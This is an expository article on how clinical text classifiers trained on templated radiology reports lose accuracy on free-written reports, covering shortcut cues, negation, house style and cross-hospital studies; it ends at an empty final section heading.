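# Distribution shift in clinical text classifiers: from templated to free-written reports

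## Templated reports, free-written reports and the classifiers that read them

A clinical text classifier is a program that assigns medical reports labels from a fixed list, such as "haemorrhage: yes" or "fracture: no", based on their text. Developers train it on labelled reports, and hospitals then run it on unlabelled ones. A difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on is called a distribution shift, and it can make the classifier less accurate. One such shift occurs when a classifier trained on reports that follow a template is used to label reports that clinicians wrote in their own words. Much of the research on this shift concerns radiology, where doctors examine X-rays and scans and write reports describing them.

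Hospitals want labels because findings written in prose are hard to count. *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction* (Mansuri, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), a study from Emory University, lists the main uses of labels: assembling groups of patients for research, filling disease registries, checking quality, and training and auditing computer systems that interpret images. Staff still do much of the registry work by reading reports and copying out the data by hand. Developers of image systems need thousands of scans labelled with what they show, and the reports written at the time are the cheapest source of those labels. Once a system is in service, the hospital needs a steady supply of new labels to compare its output with. Until recently, each new labelling job required its own custom-trained language model, according to *The Evolution of Radiology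 Image Annotation* (Flanders, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

The errors that are acceptable differ between these uses. A researcher collecting cases can accept a classifier that flags too many reports, since someone will read the flagged ones anyway, but a registry that records the labels without checking them will record every mistake.

A keyword search can miss findings that radiologists describe in other words. *PromptRad* (Lin, Lo and colleagues, 2026) tested a search for the name of each finding on 325 liver CT reports from a large medical centre. Its measure was F1, which combines the share of flagged reports that were correct with the share of true cases found. The search scored 98.3 out of 100 for haemangioma, a benign tumour that radiologists nearly always call by that name, but zero for steatosis, because the reports used the term "fatty liver".

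### How much structure a report has

Free-written reports, at one end of the range, are simply dictated. The radiologist chooses the wording, order and content, and software transcribes the speech. Even these reports usually have some structure. The European Society of Radiology observed in its original *ESR paper on structured reporting in radiology* that almost all reports already have sections for clinical information, examination protocol, findings and conclusion.

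Nobel, Kok and Robben (2020), in *Redefining the structure of structured reporting in radiology*, divide reporting beyond dictation into two levels. Level 1, structured layout, fixes the headings (such as heart, lungs, liver and spleen) and their order, and the radiologist writes sentences underneath. Some level 1 templates come with the normal findings already typed in, so the radiologist edits only what is abnormal. In level 2, structured content, software supplies the content, and the radiologist picks from a dropdown menu or fills a gap in a ready-made sentence. A templated report is one written at either level.

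Nobel and colleagues use the term "standardisation" for agreement on vocabulary. A department can have headings without it. *Perceptions of radiologists on structured reporting for cancer imaging* reports a survey of cancer imaging specialists in which only 48% of those who used structured reporting also used standardised language.

Reporting software stores a menu choice as data, so a hospital that keeps the data can look up the label without a classifier. Headings are much less useful for labeling, because the text beneath them may still be ordinary prose. Reports with menu choices are also tempting as training data, because they come already labeled.

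Radiologists have been asking for more uniform reports since 1922, yet practice remains uneven. For *ESR paper on structured reporting in radiology*, the society's update, Pinto dos Santos, Kotter and colleagues (2023) informally asked contacts around the world about practice in their countries. The answers are individual impressions, but they give a fair idea of the causes. In the United Kingdom, using templates was mostly a personal choice. In the United States, billing rules encouraged their use, because a hospital that charges for a "complete" abdominal ultrasound must mention the aorta and the inferior vena cava, and a template ensures that it does. German respondents had 26 national templates to choose from but still mostly dictated. Part of the problem is software that makes radiologists look away from the images to use menus.

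None of the six institutions in *Software-assisted structured reporting and semi-automated TNM classification for NSCLC staging*, a lung cancer study, had used structured reporting for routine staging, and their radiologists gave expected workload as the main reason. Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models for structured reporting in radiology*, add that templates take time to build and maintain, and that critics find them too rigid for nuanced interpretation.

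Templated and free-written reports also coexist within single hospitals. *Implementation of structured reporting in clinical routine* (Jorg, Halfmann and colleagues, 2023) followed seven years of voluntary template use at the university hospital in Mainz. In 2022, templates accounted for 17% of ultrasound, 13% of CT and 6% of MRI reports. The figure was 97% for whole-body trauma CT and 58% for CT of suspected pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lung arteries). Jorg and colleagues suggest that the embolism template fits badly when the scan shows something else, which happens in up to a third of these examinations. A hospital's templated reports therefore come disproportionately from examinations with a narrow question and aren't a random sample of all its reports.

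### What templates did to the language at Basel

University Hospital Basel provides a useful comparison because only part of its radiology department switched to templates. The body and chest imaging sections switched in January 2016, while the musculoskeletal section kept dictating its reports, as did neuroradiology for most examinations. Vosshenrich, Nesic and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the impact of structured reporting on the linguistic standardization*, analysed 747,393 reports from 2011 to 2020, of which 17.9% were templated.

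They used a neural network, doc2vec, to turn each report into 20 numbers, so that similarly worded reports get similar numbers. A second method, t-SNE, reduced the 20 numbers to a position on a two-dimensional map. They then measured how widely reports of the same type scattered around their centre. A small spread means that the reports resemble one another.

| Report type | How radiologists wrote it after the change | Spread in 2014 | Spread in 2019 (CT head: 2018) | Change |
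|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR angiography of the leg arteries | menu choices | 15.2 | 1.8 | −88.2% |
| CT after major trauma | headings, normal findings pre-typed | 23.2 | 10.5 | −54.7% |
| CT of abdomen and pelvis | headings, normal findings pre-typed | 18.0 | 17.9 | −0.6% |
| Chest X-ray, patient upright | template with a single section | 28.1 | 28.1 | 0% |
| CT head | free-written, as before | 33.2 | 33.1 | −0.3% |

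Across all templated types, the spread fell by 27.4%, from 21.9 to 15.9. Level 2 templates brought a larger drop (53.4%) than level 1 templates (25.4%). The spread did not fall overall in the sections that kept dictating, so it is unlikely that reports were just becoming more alike everywhere.

Not every type of exam followed the average, though. Reports on upright chest X-rays and CT of the abdomen and pelvis were as varied with templates as before, so a developer can't tell how uniform a set of reports will be just from knowing that they were templated. The percentages also need some caution. Pre-typed normal text makes reports alike whatever the radiologist adds, as Vosshenrich and colleagues acknowledge. The t-SNE method keeps near neighbours together but doesn't preserve larger distances to scale, so the direction of the changes is more trustworthy than their size. The department also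 began discouraging hedging words such as "prominent" when it brought in the templates, so the two effects can't be separated.

Templates covered only part of most reports. For ultrasound, CT and MRI, the closing "impression", where the radiologist sums up, was still written in prose. AuntMinnieEurope's *Structured reporting yields clearer radiology reports* describes an earlier analysis from the same hospital, in which the findings section shrank under structured reporting from an average of 240 characters to 102, while the impression grew from 286 to 337. Radiologists seem to have moved some of their explanation to the impression, where they could still write freely. A classifier given whole reports from such a hospital therefore still gets some free-written text, while one given only the findings section gets very little.

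### One X-ray, two reports

The following two reports are invented. They describe the same chest X-ray of the same imaginary patient.

> *Invented report A (templated)*
>
> LUNGS: Consolidation in the right lower lobe.
>
> PLEURA: Small left pleural effusion. No pneumothorax.
>
> HEART: No cardiomegaly.

> *Invented report B (free-written)*
>
> The heart is not enlarged. A little fluid has collected around the left lung, with no air in the pleural space on either side. There is air-space shadowing in the right lower lobe.

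Suppose a hospital wants to label reports for consolidation (lung tissue whose air spaces have filled up), pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), pneumothorax (air around the lung) and cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart). A radiologist reading either report would mark the first two as present and the last two as absent. Report A contains all four label names, two of them after the word "No", while Report B contains none.

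### From text to labels

A classifier first splits text into tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually one token, and a rare one is split into several. Yamagishi, Kikuchi and colleagues (2025), in *ModernBERT is More Efficient than Conventional BERT for Chest CT Findings Classification*, compared BERT with the newer ModernBERT on Japanese chest CT reports. BERT needed an average of 339.6 tokens per report, while ModernBERT, whose vocabulary is about three times as large, needed 258.1. The Japanese phrase for "was not observed", which is very common in radiology reports, took six tokens in BERT and two in ModernBERT. Length matters because BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, and the longest test report had 683.

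An encoder, a neural network that has already learned general patterns of language from a large body of text, then turns each token into a vector. This is a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding tokens, so "pneumothorax" after "No" gets a different vector from "pneumothorax" on its own. The model derives a single vector $h$ for the whole report from these token vectors. Mansuri and colleagues, for example, use the last token's vector.

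A final layer converts $h$ into one raw score, or logit, for each label $k$, using weights $w_k$ and a constant $b_k$ that it learned in training:

$$z_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k$$

The sigmoid function then squeezes each logit into a probability between 0 and 1:

$$p_k = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z_k}}$$

A decision threshold, commonly 0.5, turns the probability into a yes or no. With invented logits, report A might come out as follows.

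| Label | Logit | Probability | Label at threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consolidation | 2.2 | 0.90 | yes |
| Pleural effusion | 0.4 | 0.60 | yes |
| Pneumothorax | −3.0 | 0.05 | no |
| Cardiomegaly | −1.5 | 0.18 | no |

The classifier outputs the labels that passed the threshold, here consolidation and pleural effusion. Raising the threshold to 0.65 would remove effusion from the set, even with the same report and model. Ranking metrics such as AUROC use the probabilities before the threshold is applied, while exact match uses the final label set. Calibration concerns whether findings given a probability of 0.60 are present about 60% of the time.

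The model is a multi-label classifier, meaning it gives each label its own yes or no, and the probabilities needn't add up to 1. This is necessary in medicine because findings occur together. For example, Lin and colleagues reproduce a real liver report that is positive for cyst, metastasis and haemangioma.

Training sets the weights by penalising wrong probabilities, usually with binary cross-entropy. The penalty is $-\log p_k$ for a finding that is present and $-\log(1 - p_k)$ for one that is absent, averaged over the labels. The effusion at 0.60 has a penalty of 0.51 and the consolidation at 0.90 only 0.11, so the effusion has more influence on how the weights change. The penalty depends only on the probabilities and the labels, not on which words the model used. If a heading or a stock phrase is enough to predict the label in the training reports, the model can reduce the penalty just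 as much by relying on it.

Some models instead compute their logits by scoring words to fill a blank. Lin and colleagues append to the report the words "The radiology report is related to", followed by a blank. The logit for a finding is the model's score for filling the blank with the finding's name or a synonym, whichever scores higher, so "hepatoma" can stand in for hepatocellular carcinoma. The sigmoid and the threshold follow as before.

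A prompted language model, the kind used in chatbots, takes the report, written instructions and the list of labels as input. It answers in text, for instance with a Yes or No beside each label. As Mansuri and colleagues tested it, the model gives no probability for each label, so there is no threshold to adjust.

### Three kinds of shift

*A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) sets out the usual terms for what can change between a source hospital, whose reports trained the model, and a target hospital, which uses it. Here, $X$ is the text of a report and $Y$ is its correct labels.

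Covariate shift is a change in $P(X)$, the mix of texts, while $P(Y|X)$, the correct labels for a given text, stays the same. For example, radiologists at the target hospital may write "air-space shadowing" where those at the source hospital wrote "consolidation", but a radiologist at either hospital would label "air-space shadowing" the same way. A classifier that never saw the phrase in training may give it any logit, even though the correct label has not changed.

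With label shift, $P(Y)$ changes because findings become more or less frequent, while radiologists describe each finding as they did before. In the Emory study, for example, 81 of the 100 test reports described bleeding inside the skull, because the team deliberately picked more positive reports than routine work would supply. A hospital that ran the same classifier on the reports from every head CT would have a far larger share of normal scans, which would create many more chances for false alarms.

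Concept shift changes $P(Y|X)$, so that the same words call for a different label. This can happen when an official definition changes, as when the criteria for sepsis moved from signs of inflammation to signs of failing organs. Differences in labelling rules can have the same effect but are less visible. The radiologists who labelled the liver reports for Lin and colleagues counted a suspected finding as present, while those at Emory put hedged statements about bleeding in a separate category, "possible". A hedged statement would therefore be labelled "present" under the first rule and "possible" under the second, and a classifier cannot determine from the text alone which rule the target hospital follows. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls concept shift the hardest kind because the model needs outside information about the change, such as newly labelled examples.

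A move between hospitals usually mixes all of these. Butler and colleagues say that joint shifts are the rule in healthcare. They give no count, but the way templates spread makes the claim plausible. At Mainz, templated reports covered nearly every trauma CT, about half of the scans for pulmonary embolism and no plain X-rays, because the hospital had no templates for those. If a classifier were trained only on the templated reports and then applied to the free-written ones, the wording and the mix of diseases would change at once. A drop in its accuracy couldn't be attributed to wording alone unless someone had held the findings fixed, as in the invented pair.

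## What a classifier learns from a template, and how free writing breaks it

A spurious cue is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but isn't what makes the label correct. Shortcut learning is reliance on such cues. For example, *Spurious Correlations and Beyond* (2025) found that language models reading clinical notes tended to infer drug use from mentions of smoking or alcohol. These guesses may often be right, even though a note that mentions only cigarettes doesn't record whether the patient uses drugs.

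Templates tie wording, order and label together, which gives a classifier many potential shortcuts. Some are sensible cues, such as the word "consolidation" as a sign of consolidation. Relying on that word causes errors only if the model has learned no other sign and the radiologist describes the finding in other words.

Six features of templates can mislead a classifier in this way. Experiments support the case for set phrases, simple negation and house style (the wording habits of one hospital or department). The case for headings, explicit negatives and the separation of old findings from new ones rests on error analyses and on reasoning about how training works. None of the experiments trained a classifier on templated reports and tested it on free-written ones, so they support the individual mechanisms rather than the whole explanation.

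### The one-rule prediction for pulmonary embolism

Researchers at the Milton S. Hershey Medical Center in Pennsylvania made an unusually strong claim about how easy templates would make the task. Their paper, *Evaluating Report Text Variation and Informativeness* (2018), covered 1,133 free-written reports on chest CTs that emergency doctors ordered in 2016 to look for pulmonary embolism. Commercial software searched the text for rules that would predict the diagnosis. It came up with six, according to Radiology Business' *Can machine learning accurately interpret free-text CT exams?*

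The rules found every embolism in the validation set, but only 73% of the reports they flagged were truly positive. Their specificity was 97%, but only about 8% of the patients had an embolism, so a 3% error rate on the many negative reports produced roughly one false alarm for every three correct flags.

The reports were varied. Of 2,296 distinct words, 896 appeared in the impression of just one report. The most common term in the findings sections wasn't a form of "embolism", even though embolism was the reason for every scan.

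According to Health Data Management's *Free text in radiology reports complicates automated diagnosis*, the researchers predicted that templates would have cut the vocabulary to between 50 and 100 words, and that a single rule would then have been right every time. They had no templated reports to test this on. The prediction is plausible for a template with a compulsory embolism field, although the rule would then just look up the radiologist's answer. In *CT angiography clot burden score from data mining of structured reports*, Fink, Mayer and colleagues later wrote rules to extract data from structured embolism reports. They compared the resulting score with another way of scoring clots, not with results from free-written reports, so the one-rule prediction remains untested.

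If the prediction is right, it also explains why templates make risky training data. When one rule is always correct in training, a classifier gains almost nothing by learning another, so it has little else to use when that rule stops working.

### Set phrases

Report B has "air-space shadowing" and "a little fluid" instead of the label names, so a classifier that depends on those names would miss both findings.

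Warr, Anthony and colleagues (2026), in *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports*, measured how a model performs a familiar task on wording it wasn't trained on. They collected 30,633 reports on cancer patients in Oxford, written by 23 radiologists, each with a findings section and a conclusion. A program inserted errors into the conclusions, for example by swapping left and right or changing "mild" to "severe". The team then trained small BERT models to detect conclusions that no longer matched the findings.

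For the wording test, they retrained the models without any severity errors involving a particular pair of words, then measured recall (the share of errors found) on errors involving that pair.

| Word pair withheld | 6-layer model, pair included in training | 6-layer model, pair withheld | 12-layer model, pair included in training | 12-layer model, pair withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mild / severe | 96.2% | 71.7% | 97.4% | 71.5% |
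| mild / intense | 96.3% | 80.1% | 97.7% | 85.7% |
| faint / intense | 97.1% | 95.6% | 100.0% | 91.2% |

The models had been pre-trained on ordinary reports from the same hospital, so the words weren't new to them. They lacked only examples of those words being used wrongly. The larger model did no better than the smaller one on "mild" and "severe".

The drop of about 25 points probably overstates the effect of unfamiliar wording alone, which is likely nearer 10 points. Errors involving "mild" made up around 40% of the severity examples, so withholding them also left the models with much less to learn from. The smaller model's recall on the remaining severity errors fell too, from about 91% (calculated from the published figures) to 78.9%. The "faint" and "intense" pair is a cleaner test because it was much rarer. Withholding it led to drops of 1.5 and 8.8 points, though on only 136 test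 errors.

These models also had some protection that a classifier trained on templates would lack. During training, Warr and colleagues swapped synonyms into correct reports so that no severity word would by itself signal an error. The models clearly did more than match keywords, since the larger one found 97.3% of all errors, while a simple check for conflicting keywords and low word overlap found only 59.9%.

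Another experiment found that classifiers performed almost as well without the obvious words. *Prospective clinical indication, post-hoc report leakage, and fusion design* (2026) labelled chest X-rays from the text of their reports, with the names of the target findings either visible or masked. With the names visible, the average AUROC (the chance that a random positive report scores higher than a random negative one) was 0.979. Masking the exact names lowered it by only 0.005, and masking a longer list of terms by 0.006.

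The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is more sensitive to false alarms when findings are rare, fell further. From 0.836, it dropped by 0.052 with the exact names masked and by 0.086 with the longer list. The classifier could also have used descriptions of where a finding is, how severe it is and how it has changed, but the experiment couldn't identify which phrases mattered.

How much a classifier can recover this way depends on what else the report contains. If "consolidation" is masked in report A, only "in the right lower lobe" remains, which could apply to many findings.

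### Negation and hedging

Report A marks an absent finding by putting "No" directly before its name. In report B, "The heart is not enlarged" puts the negation after the organ and uses the adjective "enlarged" instead of the noun "cardiomegaly". A classifier that has learned only the first pattern might treat "enlarged" as a sign of disease and wrongly label the report as positive for cardiomegaly.

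In *Negation's Not Solved*, Wu, Miller and colleagues (2014) trained a negation detector on each of four collections of medical text and tested it on the others. They also tested NegEx, a widely used program that looks for trigger phrases such as "no" near a medical term. The table gives F1 scores out of 100.

| Test collection | Trained on the same collection | Trained on one other collection | Trained on all three others | NegEx rules, unmodified |
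|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHARP: radiology and breast cancer notes | 93.5 | 58.6–74.7 | 79.0 | 62.3 |
| i2b2: mostly discharge summaries | 93.6 | 80.7–82.6 | 83.9 | 82.1 |
| MiPACQ: clinical notes, medical articles and doctors' questions | 73.6 | 61.2–71.9 | 69.1 | 71.3 |
| NegEx Test Set: sentences from six types of hospital report | not tested | 59.3–95.4 | 69.9 | 95.3 |

On i2b2, a detector trained on other data lost about 10 points. This result is the most reliable, because the test set has 3,609 negated terms. The losses on SHARP are larger, but its test set has only 48. On MiPACQ, training on the same collection made little difference.

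The word "no" near a term was a leading cue in all four collections, but less common cues varied much more. "Denies", as in "patient denies chest pain", ranked 16th among the cues in MiPACQ when it appeared shortly before the term, but 2,070th in SHARP, where many of the notes are radiology reports and don't describe a conversation with the patient. When Wu and colleagues trained on i2b2 and tested on SHARP and MiPACQ, adding more i2b2 text stopped improving performance after about a fifth of the training data.

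Differences in labelling rules account for some of the losses. The i2b2 annotators counted "afebrile" (without fever) as a negated finding, for example, while the others didn't. No single factor that Wu and colleagues examined fully explained the results.

Their detector predates BERT, and newer models are better at using context. Even so, *Deep Learning Approach for Negation and Speculation Detection* found that NegBERT, a negation detector built on BERT, generalised too poorly to use without further training. The study also points out that NegEx processes one sentence at a time, so it can't use a clarification in the next sentence.

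Warr and colleagues at Oxford found seven test reports that clinicians had later corrected. Four had confused left and right, two had typing errors, and one had left out a negation. Their best small model caught only the four left-right errors. Llama 3.3, a much larger general-purpose language model, also caught four of the seven errors but missed the omitted negation. Seven reports are too few to estimate a detection rate, but the small model's results fit its training, where the inserted errors included left-right swaps but no typing errors or deleted negations.

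Hedging is harder for a classifier to interpret than plain negation. Suppose report B had also included the sentence "Early consolidation at the left base cannot be excluded." The sentence names a finding and contains the negative words "not" and "excluded", but it means that the finding is possible. A classifier trained on menu choices of "present" and "absent" would have no examples of this. It might report the finding because of its name or reject it because of the negative words, and the right answer depends on how the hospital labels doubtful cases. *ContextD*, a study of Dutch medical text, cites an earlier English system that identified negation with 90% recall but speculation with only 63%.

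### House style

The wording of a report can also reveal where it came from. If report A came from a trauma centre, where pneumothorax is common, and report B from an outpatient clinic, where it is rare, a classifier trained on reports from both would learn to treat the trauma centre's capitalised headings alone as evidence of pneumothorax. It would then produce too many false positives at a third hospital that uses the same headings for routine X-rays, and miss cases at a trauma centre where radiologists dictate freely.

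For this to happen, the text must carry information about the hospital, and the classifier must use it. *Clinical Reasoning Under a Partially Observed Objective* (George, Arun and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that the text carries this information. The researchers wanted to generate reports from cone-beam CT scans of the jaw, using 622 scans from four centres, and tested what determined which stock sentences a report contained. For the 60 most frequent sentences, the centre alone predicted whether a report would use the sentence with a mean AUROC of 0.718, compared with 0.663 for a model that used the image.

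George and colleagues probably go too far in concluding that the choice of sentence is "house style, not anatomy". Many common sentences describe which parts of the jaw the scan covers, and the dimensions recorded with the scan predicted some of these very well (0.945 for whether the lower jaw was included). If the centres scanned different areas, their sentences would differ partly for that reason.

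The study also reports that, for a typical sentence, 72.2% of uses came from the centre that used it most. That is only slightly above the two-thirds or so expected if every centre used the sentence at the same rate, because one centre supplied 412 of the 622 scans.

A test on 50 scans from a fifth centre fits the idea of house style better. The generated reports kept only 57% of their development score on BLEU-4, which measures shared word sequences of up to four words, but 99% on METEOR, which mainly measures matches between individual words. The new centre used much the same words but combined them differently.

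Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification*, show that classifiers do use this kind of information. They classified social history sections from medical notes by whether each documented drug abuse. Among notes from chronic pain patients at the University of Washington, 41.1% did, compared with 19.8% of those from intensive care patients in the MIMIC database. The gap probably reflects how the researchers selected notes rather than how common drug abuse was.

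Ding and colleagues built training sets in which 50% of the Washington notes and 20% of the MIMIC notes were positive. In the test sets, they varied these two rates but kept the overall share of positives and the mix of sources the same as in training. Any change in accuracy would therefore come from the changed link between source and label.

An ordinary classifier that used the presence of individual words had an AUPRC between 0.87 and 0.95, and did worst when the positives came mostly from MIMIC, the reverse of the training pattern. The team compared it with a classifier that also received the source $z$ as an input during training. To label a new note $x$, this second classifier averages its prediction over the possible sources:

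$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_z P(y \mid x, z)\,P(z)$$

Its AUPRC stayed between 0.90 and 0.94. When the training pattern was reversed in the test data, it beat the ordinary classifier by 0.02 to 0.04, or by up to 0.06 when both used sentence embeddings instead of individual words. When the pattern was stronger in the test data than in training, it scored 0.01 to 0.02 lower than the ordinary classifier, because the source was then a helpful clue. The effects are modest, but this experiment isolates the mechanism better than the other experiments do.

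House style can affect the labels as well as the text. Hospitals assign billing and diagnosis codes to each visit, and official guidelines often leave a choice between several acceptable codes. *Decomposing Error and Style in Automated Clinical Coding* (2026) found that these choices cluster by data source. Describing the right source's habits to an automated coder raised its F1 for diagnosis codes by up to 26 points, while describing the wrong habits lowered it by up to 21. Some apparent errors at a new hospital may therefore be differences in local convention.

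A varied training set seems to limit the problem. Wood, Kafiabadi and colleagues (2021), in *Deep learning to automate the labelling of head MRI datasets*, trained a classifier on largely unstructured reports by 17 neuroradiologists with different styles at King's College Hospital in London. When they tested it on 500 reports from another London hospital trust, its AUROC for separating normal from abnormal scans changed by only 0.001. The result shows that a classifier trained on plenty of free writing can keep its performance on reports from another hospital, although this task is simpler than labelling individual findings and the two hospitals are in the same city.

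### Headings and position

A template also fixes where each finding goes. Report A's template always puts the "HEART:" section last. Encoders such as BERT take in the position of each token, so a classifier could learn to base the cardiomegaly label on the final line. Report B has no headings and begins with the heart. It ends by describing shadowing in the lung, which a classifier that relied on position might take as evidence of cardiomegaly.

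*Negation detection in Swedish clinical text* cites an evaluation of NegEx on pathology reports in which precision ranged from 84% in one section to 19% in another. NegEx applies the same rules in every section and doesn't learn from headings, so the variation reflects differences in the text and is only indirect evidence of what a trained classifier depends on. A more direct test would be to train a classifier on templated reports and then shuffle their lines or delete their headings.

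Developers also use headings to choose which text the classifier gets. *Longitudinal Report Generation for Multimodal Brain MRI* (2026) uses a rule-based classifier to decide whether a patient's disease has progressed, and gives it only the impression. The findings section lists stable and changed items together, so a classifier that read the whole report could mistake a single incidental remark for the overall verdict. This approach fails if no heading marks the impression. Even in Oxford, where reports usually had separate findings and conclusions, Warr and colleagues left out about 6% of them because at least one section was missing.

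### Findings that the report leaves out

Report A has a line for every negative finding, while a radiologist writing freely often mentions only what is abnormal or relevant. A shorter version of report B might read "Air-space shadowing in the right lower lobe, with a little fluid around the left lung." Anyone who knows how radiologists write would assume the heart is normal and there is no pneumothorax. A classifier trained on templates has had no examples from which to learn this inference.

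In a simplified model, the logit for pneumothorax is a constant plus a weight for whichever phrase appears in the report. Every templated report contains either "No pneumothorax" or "Pneumothorax seen", so training determines only the sum of the constant and each phrase's weight. Very different values of the constant and weights can give the same sums.

| | Constant | Weight of "No pneumothorax" | Weight of "Pneumothorax seen" | Probability, first phrase | Probability, second phrase | Probability, neither phrase |
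|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | −3 | 0 | +6 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Model 2 | +1 | −4 | +2 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.73 |

The two models give identical results on every templated report, so no test on such reports could distinguish them. When a free-written report doesn't mention pneumothorax, model 1 correctly gives a low probability and model 2 raises a false alarm. Real encoders are more complicated, but their training data has the same gap.

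The Emory study offers a partial parallel. Mansuri and colleagues trained their models only on reports that described bleeding. One model, trained on synthetic reports, then found some type of bleeding in 8 of 19 reports on patients who had none. The team links these false positives to the lack of negative examples, but that can't be the whole cause, because another model, trained only on real reports of bleeding, made no such errors on the same 19 reports.

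Radiologists also leave abnormalities out of their reports. Wood and colleagues compared their classifier's labels with the reports and with what neuroradiologists saw on the scans. For vascular abnormalities, AUROC was 0.956 against the reports and 0.883 against the scans. For encephalomalacia (permanent damage to brain tissue), it fell from 0.977 to 0.922.

They suggest that radiologists skip minor findings when they have something more important to report, and that they write for the doctor who asked for the scan. A radiologist may mention slight shrinkage of the brain to a neurologist investigating dementia but not to a surgeon treating an aneurysm. No text classifier can recover a finding that isn't in the text. A template with a required line for each finding would at least prompt the radiologist to record it.

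### Old findings, history and comparisons

Report A describes only the current X-ray, but free-written reports often include the patient's history and earlier scans. If report B included the sentence "The right pneumothorax seen on Tuesday has resolved", a classifier trained on templates would probably mark pneumothorax as present because the word "No" doesn't come before it. The classifier can also miss a finding that is still present. If the radiologist writes only "No change since the previous film", the patient may still have an effusion that the report no longer names.

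Wood and colleagues describe a related error. Their classifier labelled a report abnormal, giving the most weight to words about a "well defined lesion" that "remains unchanged in size". The neuroradiologists had labelled it normal because the lesion was probably an enlarged fluid-filled space around a blood vessel, which they counted as normal unless very large.

In another case, the classifier gave the most weight to the repeated phrase "normal intracranial appearances" and labelled the report normal. The radiologist had considered a finding insignificant, but the labelling team had counted it as abnormal because they wanted to be as sensitive as possible.

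Both cases involve a judgement about clinical importance as well as a misleading phrase, so they aren't pure examples of confusion about time. The weights show which words contributed most to the classifier's summary of the report, but they don't prove that those words caused the error. Wood and colleagues could have tested this by deleting "remains unchanged in size" and running the classifier again.

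## How much accuracy is lost on other hospitals' reports

Classifiers tested on another hospital's reports have ranged from losing no accuracy to missing nearly every positive case. Most studies that give scores for both the original and the new hospital date from 2020 to 2023 and used models that are now old. They help identify the conditions under which accuracy falls, but they can't be used to predict how a current system would do. Both sets of reports in these studies were also mostly free-written, so the wording probably changed less between them than it would between templated and free-written reports.

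### A swap between Lausanne and Geneva

RECIST is a set of criteria for classifying a cancer's response to treatment as complete response, partial response, stable disease or progressive disease. Mottin, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual RECIST classification of radiology reports using supervised learning*, trained classifiers to assign these categories to French-language reports, 120 from Lausanne University Hospital and 122 from Geneva University Hospitals. The classifiers used weighted counts of words and short phrases taken only from each report's conclusion, which averaged about 34 words.

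The team built the best classifier it could for each hospital, then swapped the classifiers between hospitals. The last column of the table gives the accuracy of the classifier trained on the receiving hospital's own reports.

| Task | Trained in | Accuracy at home | Accuracy at the other hospital | Accuracy of the other hospital's own classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive or not | Lausanne | 90% | 80% | 89% |
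| Progressive or not | Geneva | 89% | 85% | 90% |
| Four categories | Lausanne | 87% | 69% | 83% |
| Four categories | Geneva | 83% | 78% | 87% |

The last column helps show whether a classifier does worse at a new hospital simply because the reports there are harder. Harder reports explain little of the loss here, since the local classifier beat the imported one by 5 to 14 points every time.

With only about 120 test reports, a drop of 4 points could easily be due to chance, while a drop of 18 points is very unlikely to be. The scores on the original hospital's reports are also probably slightly too high. Mottin and colleagues compared seven methods, each with many settings, apparently on the same reports they used for the final scores, so the best-scoring combinations would have lost some accuracy even on new reports from the same hospital.

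The researchers attribute the errors mainly to differences in writing style. Some reports didn't follow the hospital's own template and had no conclusion section, and the varied phrasing included many words that appeared once or never in the training data. But the researchers didn't count how many errors each problem caused, and the mix of cases also differed, with progressive disease making up 47% of the Lausanne reports and 33% of the Geneva reports.

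The two causes seem to work together in the weakest category, complete response. The Lausanne classifier had only 12 examples of it to train on, and its F1 for the category was 75% on Lausanne reports and 48% on Geneva reports. Twelve short conclusions can't contain many of the ways a radiologist might write that a tumour has gone, so when a category is rare in training, the classifier is also trained on little of its possible wording.

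Differences in labelling rules are a less likely explanation, because all the hospitals followed the same written guidelines. At least two people labelled each conclusion, and the team discarded reports on which the labellers couldn't agree. Removing these ambiguous reports probably raised the scores at both hospitals above what routine use would produce.

### From Mumbai to an American database

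In *Clinical Concept-Based Radiology Reports Classification Pipeline for Lung Carcinoma*, Mithun, Jha and colleagues (2023) found a much larger loss when they tested classifiers trained in India on reports from the United States. They trained three models on 1,500 CT and PET/CT reports from Tata Memorial Hospital in Mumbai to recognise reports that named lung carcinoma. One was XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, and the other two were LSTMs, an older type of neural network that processes text word by word. For comparison, experts wrote search rules based on 200 other reports from the hospital.

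The team then tested each method on about 500 reports from MIMIC-III, an American database. The table shows sensitivity, the share of positive reports that each method found.

| Method | Mumbai reports | American reports |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 84% | 46% |
| XGBoost | 73% | 0.4% |
| Smaller LSTM | 60% | 28% |
| Larger LSTM | 79% | 0.6% |

The overall sensitivities for the LSTMs on the American reports are much higher in the paper's text than in its results table. The figures above come from the table and are consistent with the 62% accuracy the paper reports for both networks.

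Accuracy understates how badly the models did. XGBoost called almost every American report negative, but its accuracy fell only from 75% to 62% because about 62% of those reports were negative.

The share of positive reports was about 40% in Mumbai and 38% in the American sample, so a change in the frequency of lung carcinoma can't explain the drop in accuracy. Mithun and colleagues attribute it to the small amount of training data and differences in how the two collections name the disease. Radiologists in Mumbai often wrote "ca lung" or "carcinoma lung", and the rules matched such phrases. Even on Mumbai reports, the rules missed small variations such as "ca left lung", because of the extra word.

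The learned models may never have picked up the phrases. The labels depended on a short list of them, so a model that had learned the list should have found nearly every positive report in Mumbai, but the models missed between 21% and 40%. They may have relied on other words common in reports on lung cancer patients, and those words would be even more specific to one hospital's patients and habits.

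This is the strongest evidence that wording can cause large losses in accuracy, but the country, the patients and the types of scan changed too. The label also depended unusually heavily on wording, because it recorded whether a report used a certain name rather than whether the patient had a certain finding.

### Glasgow's classifiers on reports from Boston

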